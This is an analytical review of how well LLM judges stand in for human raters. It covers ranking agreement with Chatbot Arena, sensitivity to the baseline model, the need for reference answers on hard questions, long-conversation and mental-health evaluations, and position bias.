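Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for answers that people give on questions where they have no settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that if some votes on chatbot answers are non-attitudes, a judge's high agreement with them is meaningless. This claim seems too strong. If people voted at random, no judge could agree with them more often than chance, so random votes would make a judge look worse than it is. Only errors that people and judges share can make it look better. The objection is stronger if the votes depend on something irrelevant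 that might also affect judges, such as how the interface frames the question.

Zheng and colleagues proposed LLM judges as a way to approximate human preferences, which is a more modest aim than measuring quality in some deeper sense. For many requests, it is hard to say what that deeper sense would be. A travel post about Hawaii, for example, is good if readers enjoy it and find it useful. If a judge can predict which of two posts most readers would prefer, its verdict is useful to a developer, and it matters little whether the judge decides the way readers do. Chehbouni and colleagues don't reject LLM judges either. They think that, used properly, judges could allow longer and more realistic evaluations and spare people from rating harmful material.

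This argument is strongest when the reader is the authority on what makes a good answer. It is weaker when an answer, such as a medical explanation or a piece of code, can contain errors the reader won't notice. A judge that agrees well with people can still be poor at finding errors. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa with people's votes on MT-Bench, but 20th at identifying the correct answers on JudgeBench.

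A more direct way to test what a judge measures is to edit an answer and check whether the verdict changes when it should. Chen and colleagues did this with scientific claims, asking seven judges whether each claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording or format, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed the correct verdict, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins or by removing a "may". Human annotators, not models, decided which edits changed the correct verdict.

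Chen and colleagues then set each judge's threshold so that its verdicts were stable under the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept the same verdict 94.5% of the time after those edits, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when the right verdict had changed. They were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened than when it had been made to sound more certain. These were short scientific claims, so the numbers may not hold for conversations. A judge with this weakness could still agree well with human voters if the voters missed the same changes or rarely saw answers that differed in this way.

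## Do judged benchmarks rank models as people do?

Most readers of a benchmark see only its ranking of the models, not the individual verdicts. With enough prompts, a judge's random errors leave that ranking intact, but errors that favour one model can change it.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose people prefer model X's answer to the baseline's on 60 of 100 prompts, model Y's on 55 and model Z's on 50. Two judges then grade the same 300 answers.

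| | X | Y | Z | Verdicts that match people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 55 | 50 | |
| Judge 1 reverses a quarter of its verdicts at random | 55 | 52.5 | 50 | 75% |
| Judge 2 errs only on Z, turning 12 losses into wins | 60 | 55 | 62 | 96% |

Judge 1 keeps the models in order despite making far more mistakes than Judge 2, which is nearly always right but ranks the weakest model first. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual tests of judges for counting a judge's errors without checking how they are distributed across models.

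Judge 1's scores are averages, so with only 100 prompts, chance would often change the order of the models. Its errors also halve the gaps between models, so it needs about four times as many prompts as an error-free judge to establish those gaps with the same confidence, whereas more prompts would not help Judge 2.

According to a mathematical analysis in *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), a judge that treats every model alike ranks them correctly when answers are either good or bad. If the judge passes a share a of good answers and a smaller share b of bad ones, a model with a share q of good answers scores b + (a − b)q, which rises with q. With three or more levels of quality, the ranking can be wrong. For example, a judge might correctly give bad answers 1 and great answers 3, but give middling answers 2.8 when they deserve 2. A model whose answers are half bad and half great deserves an average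 of 2.0 and gets it. A model with 90% middling and 10% bad answers deserves 1.9 but gets 2.62, so the judge reverses their order even though it scores both by the same rule.

Real judges make both kinds of error. Gera and colleagues tested ten LLMs, each prompted in four ways, and eight reward models, which are trained to score answers. These 48 judges scored the Arena-Hard v0.1 answers of 63 models, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's ranking for difficult English prompts. The best judge reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, which means it put about one in twelve pairs of models in the opposite order to the human ranking. Many judges shared some mistakes. Most strongly favoured Athene-70B, often ranking it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median place among the judges was 38th. Judges that treated models more unevenly also tended to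 produce worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56).

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found the same mixture in newer judges. They took 4,000 Arena votes on nine models and had five judges assess the same answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30 with the voters, yet each put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the voters' order, for a tau of 0.89. The other three judges did worse, with taus from 0.17 to 0.67. (The lowest belongs to GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning switched off.)

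Han and Kim also checked how many verdicts each judge needed to reliably identify the model voters preferred. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs where voters had a clear preference. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on eight of the 23 at every sample size they tried, up to 100 verdicts. It scored Anthropic's and Google's models higher than voters did, and Mistral's and Alibaba's lower. Voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while Opus 5.5 placed it fourth. The voters weren't necessarily right, because a judge could differ from them by giving more weight to correctness. But if the aim is to predict the Arena's ranking, collecting more verdicts from the same judge won't remove this kind of preference.

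### How Arena-Hard's builders tested its ranking

In 2024, Li and colleagues argued that rank correlation was too coarse a test for a benchmark, because it gives a confident ordering and a lucky guess the same credit. They proposed three new measures, including these two:

- *Separability* is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. To get the intervals, Li and colleagues repeatedly resampled the judge's verdicts and recalculated every model's score.
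- *Agreement with confidence* gives a pair +1 if the benchmark and Chatbot Arena both separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them. The final figure is the average over pairs.

They applied both to 20 of the Arena's top models as of April 2024.

| | Arena-Hard v0.1 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
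|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% | 85.8% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% | – |
| Spearman's rho with the Arena | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 | – |
| Kendall's tau with the Arena | 0.800 | 0.779 | 0.642 | – |

The three benchmarks do almost equally well on Spearman's rho, but MT-Bench separated only 43 of the 190 model pairs, compared with 166 for Arena-Hard. MT-Bench put the models in roughly the right order overall, but for most pairs its scores gave little reason to be sure which model was better.

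The published agreement figures don't quite fit their definition. A pair that the benchmark can't separate counts as zero, so agreement should never exceed separability, yet it does for both Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Li and colleagues probably averaged over only the pairs that the Arena separates. In that case, the 43 pairs that MT-Bench separates could give it an agreement of at most about 26%, which is close to the published figure. MT-Bench would then have put nearly all of those pairs in the same order as the Arena, and its weakness would be a lack of precision.

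High separability doesn't guarantee that a benchmark ranks models as people do. In another experiment, Li and colleagues drew 250 random prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. These prompts separated 75.6% of model pairs, but agreement with the Arena was only 36.4%, so the benchmark must have put many pairs in the wrong order with high confidence. The confidence intervals account only for sampling error. If the judge or the prompts favour one model, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong score.

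With 250 WildChat prompts filtered for difficulty and other qualities, separability rose to 86.7% and agreement to 88.6%. This also suggests that Arena-Hard's good results don't come only from taking its prompts from the Arena itself. (The 98.6% that the paper advertises comes from a version that adjusts both the judge's verdicts and the human votes for length and formatting.)

### When the models are close

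The 20 models in that test ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-70B-chat, so many of the pairs were easy to rank. Developers more often need to compare two versions of the same model. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) therefore recalculated Kendall's tau using only pairs of models with nearly equal benchmark scores. The largest gap they allowed on each benchmark was the improvement that recent papers typically report, which is two points on most benchmarks and half a point on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

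AlpacaEval 2's length-corrected ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.869 with the Arena's ranking across all models and 0.196 among models less than two points apart. The last column below converts tau into the share of close pairs that the benchmark puts in the same order as people do, ignoring ties. Guessing would give 50%.

| Benchmark | Tau, all models | Margin for close pairs | Tau, close pairs | Close pairs in the human order |
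|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 0.869 | 2 | 0.196 | 60% |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 0.815 | 2 | 0.319 | 66% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 | 0.207 | 60% |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.5 | 0.349 | 67% |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 2 | 0.384 | 69% |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 2 | 0.076 | 54% |

MixEval combines questions from existing benchmarks. WildBench had too few close pairs for a comparable figure. Its tau was 0.824 across all models and 0.440 among models within ten points of each other.

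Suppose a paper reports that a new training method raised a model's AlpacaEval score from 40 to 41.5. For gaps this small, AlpacaEval and the Arena's voters agree on which model is better in about 60% of pairs, compared with about 93% of all pairs (an overall tau of 0.869). Xu and colleagues estimate that over 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, a family of methods for training models on people's choices, report only AlpacaEval as evidence of this kind.

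Sampling noise could produce these low figures even if the judge is good. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the choice of prompts alone gives a score a standard error of nearly two points, so even a perfect judge would often misorder models this close. The human ranking is uncertain too. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* reports that removing a very small, deliberately chosen share of the votes can reorder the leading models on Chatbot Arena. Whatever the cause of the low figures, a gain of 1.5 points is weak evidence for the paper's claim.

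Uncertainty in the human ranking can't be the whole explanation, though. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, selected pairs of models with close Arena ratings, then dropped those whose confidence intervals overlapped, so that the votes clearly favoured one model in every remaining pair. Agreement between the benchmarks and the Arena still fell sharply as the ratings gap narrowed.

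Leaderboards may also be an imperfect way to compare two versions of one model. If the new training mainly changes the model's style, for example by making answers longer, a judge's preference for that style could account for the entire gain in score. But the two versions often share a writing style, in which case the judge's preference might affect both equally and cancel out.

### Why 20 models give an imprecise correlation

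Lushtaku and colleagues also used their test on recent Arena votes to compare each judge's ranking of the 20 models with the voters' ranking. Spearman's rho was between 0.67 and 0.78 for the prompted judges, well below the 0.9 or more that earlier benchmarks reported. They attribute the drop to the models, which are stronger than those in the earlier benchmarks and much closer together in ability.

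| Judge | Spearman's rho | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.78 | 0.47 to 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.75 | 0.39 to 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.73 | 0.37 to 0.91 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.28 to 0.87 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B, trained to judge | 0.48 | 0.03 to 0.80 |

The intervals are so wide because each model supplies only one point to the correlation, however many answers the judge reads. Lushtaku and colleagues calculated them by resampling the models, to see how much rho would vary with a different selection. Ranking one model ten places too high lowers rho from 1 to 0.92 in a list of 20 models, but only to 0.997 in a list of 63. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.90 with 20 models and 0.65 to 0.82 with 100.

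These results therefore give little basis for preferring DeepSeek V3.2 to Qwen3.5-27B as a ranker. Han and Kim had the same difficulty with nine models. They simulated judges with the same rates of ties and errors as the real ones, but with the errors placed at random. Every real judge's tau, including GPT-6 Luna's, fell within the range these simulations produced. The ranking alone couldn't show whether a judge favoured particular models, so they compared the judge's scores with the voters' for each provider.

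Correlations can be lower still on specialised tasks. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that rankings from LLM judges and human panels typically had a Spearman's rho of 0.35 or less.

### How the baseline changes the ranking

Comparing every candidate with one baseline saves a lot of money, but it assumes that two models' results against a third show which of the two is better. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but then prefer C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, such loops were rare between whole models, but inconsistency grew as the models became more similar. Rankings also depended heavily on which of 20 models was the baseline.

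Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, studied this choice in more detail ("anchor" is their word for the baseline). They had five open-weight judges compare every pair of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0, which took 173,250 comparisons per judge. They could then treat any one model as the baseline, rank the others by their results against it, and check how closely that ranking matched the one from all pairs.

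With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average tau between the two rankings was 0.90. Tau was highest (0.957) when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength, and lowest (0.818) when it was o3, the strongest model in the set. Mid-ranked baselines gave the most accurate rankings, and the strongest and weakest gave the least accurate. The same pattern appeared with the other judges, with AlpacaEval's prompts, and when the judged rankings were compared with the Arena's human ranking.

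A very strong baseline wastes comparisons because nearly everyone loses to it. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models. If two candidates both lose on a prompt, the result doesn't help to decide which of them is better. A very weak baseline has the opposite problem, because both candidates win. If a share p of the candidates beats the baseline on a prompt, the chance that two randomly chosen candidates get different results is about

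$$2p(1-p).$$

A comparison of two candidates is informative when one beats the baseline and the other loses to it. This happens in 50% of comparisons when half the candidates beat the baseline, but in only 18% when one in ten does. Arena-Hard's five labels recover some information because they can distinguish a narrow loss from a heavy one. Counting those differences, 45% of comparisons were informative with o3 as the baseline. The highest share among the 22 baselines was 61%, for o3-mini, which the benchmark itself uses as the baseline for hard prompts.

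Even with the best baseline, therefore, 39% of the comparisons don't help tell two candidates apart, which limits how small a difference a benchmark can detect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if the judge favours one candidate on 55% of the informative prompts, a standard test needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The benchmark would then need 1,012 prompts in total with the best baseline and 1,372 with o3. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750. For a 60% preference, totals of 251 and 341 are enough.

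Comparing models with a single baseline can distort their ranking even when humans are the judges. Xu and colleagues took 55,000 human votes from the Arena and ranked models only by their results against one opponent. They did this for ten opponents, and tau with the Arena's official ranking was between 0.40 and 0.58. Some of the disagreement is noise, because each ranking used only a fraction of the votes. But the ranking based on GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's baseline, agreed least with the official one, even though it used the most votes.

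Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge, or more. For a given judge, the best and worst baselines differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in their tau with the human ranking. When the judges compared all pairs, the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options, and there were 22 baselines but only five judges. The standard deviations are closer, at 0.057 across baselines with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and about 0.07 across judges, so the baseline and the judge seem to matter about equally.

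Using several baselines may help. Among models within two points of each other, WildBench's average over three baselines had a tau of 0.455, while no single baseline had a tau above zero. This is weak evidence, because ordering eight pairs correctly and three incorrectly would give the same tau. Averaging also takes three times as many comparisons. When Xu and colleagues spread AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons over several baselines, they found no consistent improvement.

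Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend that a developer with two versions of a model compare them directly, with no outside baseline. Three models can also be compared in pairs, since this takes three comparisons, the same number as comparing each model with an outside baseline. For a longer leaderboard, they suggest using a mid-ranked model as the baseline, after a trial on a few prompts. In their tests, ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative baselines. The baseline also needs regular review, because a mid-ranked model becomes relatively weak as newer models join the leaderboard.

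At best, a better baseline gives the ranking the judge would produce by comparing every pair of models. In this experiment, those complete rankings had a tau of 0.33 to 0.51 with the Arena's, depending on the judge, so even the best of the five judges put about a quarter of the pairs in the opposite order from the voters.

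## When is a judge least able to stand in for a person?

Judges are least able to replace an expert when they can't work out the right answer themselves. Several experiments support this and show that giving the judge a correct reference answer removes most of the problem. The evidence on long conversations and emotional support is weaker. Judges often do badly there too, but few studies have tested the strongest models, and it is often unclear how well another person would do.

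### Answers the judge can't check

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two weak models' answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, for 20 trials. With the default prompt, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 trials. When instructed to solve the problem before judging, it failed in six. It failed in only three when it first solved the problem in a separate prompt and the judging prompt included that solution as a reference answer.

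In the second method, GPT-4 could see the candidates' answers while it worked out its own solution, and it often made exactly the same mistakes. In the third method, it couldn't see the answers. With so few trials, the difference between six failures and three could easily be luck, but the drop from 14 to three is much less likely to be.

If a judge can't solve a problem, though, its own reference answer will be wrong too, and the method may not help at all.

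Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *No Free Labels*. They had financial professionals write BFF-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations about business and finance. In one, the user asks how an accounting standard treats short leases, then how a particular telephone lease would affect a set of accounts. Each question and its reference answer took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after correcting 15 faulty reference answers.

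Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Human experts marked each response three times and failed it if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges. The experts' marks on these models' own answers showed which questions each judge could answer.

The table gives each judge's kappa with the experts when it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. "Own" means the judge wrote its own reference answer, as in the 2023 method.

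| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own | Expert's | Could not answer: no reference | Own | Expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

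Without an expert's reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it couldn't answer. Writing its own reference helped each judge on questions it could answer, but it helped none of them on the rest, and four of the five did slightly worse. A judge that has written a wrong reference may be more likely to reject a correct answer.

GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it failed rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when it was given an expert's reference answer, so it could recognise the errors once it knew the right answer. The questions a judge fails are probably harder in general, and the mistakes in their answers might also be harder to spot, but this can't explain most of the gap.

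These pairs were also easier than real judging, because one answer was always right and the other always wrong. When the judges marked single answers correct or incorrect without a reference answer, none had a kappa above 0.18 on questions it couldn't answer itself. With an expert's reference answer, GPT-4o reached 0.81.

Giving the judge a good reference can matter more than using a good judge. With references written by the experts, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the experts at least as well as GPT-4o did without references. On pairs that the judge couldn't answer, Qwen's kappa was 0.63 and GPT-4o's was 0.30.

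Krumdick and colleagues then asked whether an expert has to write the reference. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, they compared the experts' references with GPT-4o's own answers, which the experts had checked. The five judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with the experts' references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's, and 0.46 with no reference. When they edited the references to make them wrong, kappa fell to 0.21. The judges mostly followed the faulty reference and marked correct answers wrong, though they sometimes identified the error and disregarded the reference.

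Krumdick and colleagues conclude that it is enough for people to check references written by a model. This would save a lot of work only on questions that the model gets right. GPT-4o answered 68% of BFF-Bench correctly, so an expert would still have to write or repair references for about a third of the questions, the ones where judges most need help. But a benchmark's builders only have to do this once, and the judge may then use the references for hundreds of candidate models.

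References also help less with requests that have many good answers, such as the Hawaii travel post.

### Newer judges and harder questions

The judges in that experiment are now old, and newer ones can answer far more questions. The change is large on JudgeBench, the set of right and wrong answers that Norman and colleagues used.

For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected difficult exam, reasoning, maths and programming questions whose answers a program could check. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept those it got right only some of the time. From these they made 350 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers, a judge couldn't find the right one just by recognising a better model's style.

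With Arena-Hard's judging prompt, GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 56.6% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 64.3%. The best judge was o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. More reasoning improved its accuracy, from 70.6% on its lowest reasoning setting to 76.6% on the middle one and 80.9% on the highest.

Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, not 50%. They describe GPT-4o's result as only slightly better than guessing, which understates it against that baseline.

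When Norman and colleagues tested judges on the same 350 pairs in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the correct label on 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6%. Older and smaller models scored much lower, with 66.7% for GPT-4o, 65.6% for Mixtral 8x22B and 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-4o's figure is ten points higher than in Tan and colleagues' study, which may be because the scoring differs. The top two models' kappas of 0.84 and 0.88 would normally correspond to 92% and 94% agreement, so their reported percentages may be slightly too high.

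This doesn't mean that they can now check any answer. Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the JudgeBench questions directly, and found that judging ability closely followed solving ability:

| Model | Solved the question | Picked the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

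These columns aren't strictly comparable, because guessing is more likely to succeed when there are only two options. The match between solving and judging also varied by subject. In maths, GPT-4o solved 59% of the questions but judged 75% of the pairs correctly, while in programming it solved 74% and judged only 60% correctly. Checking a proof may be easier than finding one, but a judge that reads a program without running it can easily miss a bug.

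Another test suggests that judges have particular trouble spotting the kinds of mistakes they make themselves. Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, again keeping only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o's accuracy fell much less, from 56.6% on its own pairs to 53.9% on Claude's.

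The JudgeBench questions were difficult for the best models of 2024, and the best models of 2026 can probably solve most of them. A benchmark meant to separate today's strongest models needs questions that some of them get wrong, and a judge of similar strength will get many of those wrong too. Better judges can therefore grade harder questions without reference answers, but they will still need references for the hardest questions as long as the candidates keep improving as well.

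### Long conversations

MT-Bench shows the judge the whole exchange in one prompt because GPT-4 mixed up the two assistants' earlier answers when it saw each turn in a separate prompt. For a pairwise comparison, the judge therefore reads two requests and four answers, which is manageable, but the prompt grows with every turn. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, found that two full conversations of 25 minutes or more wouldn't fit together in many models' input.

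The researchers used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers from a collection called CANDOR. Participants had been surveyed afterwards on how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well it went, and the researchers combined their answers into a single score. Four open models then rated the conversations from 0 to 10, using either the transcript or, for three of the models, the audio.

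Spearman's correlation between a judge's ratings and the participants' was never above 0.32, even with the best of several prompts for each judge. The judges could separate extreme cases. When one conversation was among the most successful and the other among the least, the best judge's ratings put them in the right order 94% of the time. But always choosing the longer transcript was right 83% of the time, presumably because people who enjoy talking to each other keep going. On more ordinary pairs, the best judge was right 66% of the time, and choosing the longer transcript was right 61% of the time.

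Comparing two conversations directly did not help. Phi-4-Multimodal ordered the extreme pairs correctly 94% of the time when it rated each conversation's audio separately, but only 50% of the time when it had to choose between the two, because it nearly always picked the first. Qwen3.5-27B did about equally well both ways. Pairwise comparison can reveal small differences between short answers, but a judge that can't handle two long conversations at once may do better rating them separately.

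The correlation of 0.32 doesn't show that a person would do better than the judge, because the experiment has no ratings from outside listeners. The participants knew whether they had enjoyed themselves, but the judge had to infer it from what they said, as would a person listening to the recording.

The same researchers did compare judges with outside listeners on 200 calls in which someone booked or changed a flight. For each task, the caller spoke to four AI voice systems and a human agent. The listeners then decided which agent had done the task better. An individual listener agreed with the others 84.2% of the time. The judges agreed with the listeners' majority between 38% and 65% of the time, and only one judge was clearly better than chance. Always choosing the shorter call would have matched the majority 65% of the time.

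Longer conversations tended to be better when they were friendly chats and worse when they were bookings, so a judge that always preferred the longer conversation would seem competent on the chats and fail on the bookings. This might explain the lowest score, since always choosing the longer booking call would be right only 35% of the time.

These calls averaged just over five minutes, so length alone can't explain the judges' failure. The judges' ability is a more likely cause. They had roughly 6 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and most had been built to process audio, unlike the strongest text judges. The results are a good reason not to use these models to judge calls, but we can infer little from them about how well a leading model would judge a good transcript.

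Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, studied written dialogue instead. They hired professional writers to write conversations averaging 11.3 turns, such as a chef helping a beginner with a recipe or an adviser helping a student choose a degree. At each point, a model saw the conversation so far and wrote the next turn. Five people then rated how closely the model's turn matched the writer's in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable way to continue.

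The LLM judges' verdicts on content correlated only 0.23 to 0.40 with the human ratings, while a simpler method's scores correlated 0.58. That method converted both turns into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar the lists were.

The simpler method had an advantage because the raters were mainly judging similarity. A model's turn could be better than the writer's and still get a low content rating, so the 0.58 doesn't show that the method can recognise a good reply. The question about reasonableness comes closer to measuring quality, and both methods failed to predict the answers to it, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.17. But people called well over 80% of real models' turns reasonable, which left little variation for any method to predict.

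Some of the judging prompts were also confusing. One asks whether "the continuation" seems natural, but it uses that label for the human writer's turn, not the model's. That prompt produced the lowest correlation, 0.23. Confusing wording can't fully explain the low correlations, though, because a judge given the human raters' own instructions reached only 0.36.

Length probably did not cause the trouble either. These conversations had many turns, but the text before each judged turn averaged only 560 characters, or about 100 words. Subasic and colleagues repeated the test on Arena conversations, most of which had a single exchange. One judging prompt did better there than on the longer dialogues (0.41 against 0.26) and another did worse (0.32 against 0.40), so performance did not generally decline with length.

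The raters often disagreed with each other too, with an average kappa of 0.33. When all five gave the same rating, a judge using the same five-point scale matched it 63% of the time. When only two agreed, it matched their rating 34% of the time. Part of the low correlation therefore comes from turns where the raters disagreed, but the judge still missed more than a third of the unanimous ratings.

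These studies show that judges can do badly on dialogue, but not that they get worse as a conversation goes on. None of them ran a proper test of length, which would give one judge the same kind of exchange at different points in longer and longer conversations and compare its judgments with those of people who had read the same text.

### Emotional support and specialist help

In most dialogue benchmarks, the judge gives one overall verdict. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) instead separates seven qualities of a reply to someone seeking support. It groups guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety as "cognitive support", and places empathy, helpfulness and understanding on the affective, or emotional, side.

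One study used 1,000 requests for help, each with one human reply and nine replies from different models. Three people with psychiatric training rated every reply from 1 to 5 on several qualities, without knowing who or what had written it, for a total of 70,000 ratings. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the same replies.

Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's ratings over the 1,000 conversations. They then used an intraclass correlation to measure how closely the differences a judge found between models matched those the experts found, with 1 being a perfect match. This version ignores constant differences, so a judge that rates every model half a point too high can still score 1. The table gives the range of correlations across the four judges and how far their average ratings were above or below the experts'. The third column is the gap between the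 experts' highest-rated and lowest-rated models.

| Quality | Type | Gap between best and worst model | Consistency with experts | Judge's rating minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Affective | 1.52 | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Guidance | Cognitive | 1.44 | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | Cognitive | 1.44 | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | Affective | 0.98 | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
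| Understanding | Affective | 0.82 | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | Cognitive | 0.81 | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | Cognitive | 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

Badawi and colleagues classed safety as unreliable for all four judges and relevance for three of them. The judges were most reliable on guidance and informativeness. On empathy, they ranked the models similarly to the experts but rated them more than half a point too high. The empathy results are also uncertain because they depend on only nine models. Claude's consistency on empathy, for example, was 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

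Two of the four cognitive qualities came out worst, so the results don't divide clearly between cognitive and affective qualities. Badawi and colleagues suggest that judges may lack the specialist knowledge to assess safety and relevance. A simpler explanation is that the models differed little on the qualities where judges did worst. As the third column shows, the three qualities with the lowest average consistency are also the three on which the experts saw the smallest differences between models. All the models had average safety ratings between 4.46 and 4.96, for example. When the true differences are that small, even minor errors can change the order and produce a low correlation.

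This makes the safety result weaker evidence against the judges, but it doesn't show that they are safe to use. Someone running a support service needs to catch the rare reply that could hurt somebody, and an average over 1,000 conversations can hide it. How well a judge ranks the models doesn't show whether it would catch that reply. To find out, researchers would need to count how many replies the judge missed from a set that experts had marked as dangerous.

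The judges' high empathy ratings matter less if a developer only wants to know which model is more empathetic, because adding the same amount to every model's score doesn't change the ranking. But a judge's average of 4.7 out of 5 shouldn't be read as near-perfect empathy, because the experts' average for the same models was about 4.0. The experts and judges also saw only one request and one reply each time. A reply that seems warm once might become irritating if the assistant gave a version of it every day.

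Even in less sensitive settings, people can mean different things by the same rating. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) had 24 trained people rate conversations with assistants that gave technical help with Microsoft's cloud service. The raters scored their overall satisfaction from 1 to 4, and some used the high and low ends of the scale much more than others, so no single set of judge scores could match every rater.

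GPT-3.5's satisfaction ratings were a poor guide to users' own ratings. Hashemi and colleagues trained a small network to adjust GPT-3.5's ratings to each user's rating habits, which helped, but the predictions were still poor. They improved much more when the network also used GPT-3.5's answers to eight narrower questions, such as how natural and concise the assistant was and whether it cited good sources. The typical error then fell below half a point, about half that of the unadjusted ratings. The answers to the narrower questions contained information about users' satisfaction that GPT-3.5's overall rating didn't capture, but the researchers needed several hundred human ratings to use it.

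## What besides quality sways a judge?

A judge has to give a verdict even when it can't tell which answer is better. Its choice may then depend on which answer comes first, how long or well formatted each one is, or which model wrote it. A consistent preference for long answers, for example, raises the score of every model that writes them.

### Which answer comes first

Researchers test for position bias by showing a judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues deliberately made this test hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, which gave pairs so similar that people might struggle to choose between them.

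| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Claude-v1 was partly reacting to the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, it kept its verdict on 56.2% of pairs and favoured the second answer more often than the first. GPT-4's 65% overstates the problem on an ordinary benchmark, where one answer is usually better. When the two models were most unequal, GPT-4 almost never changed its verdict.

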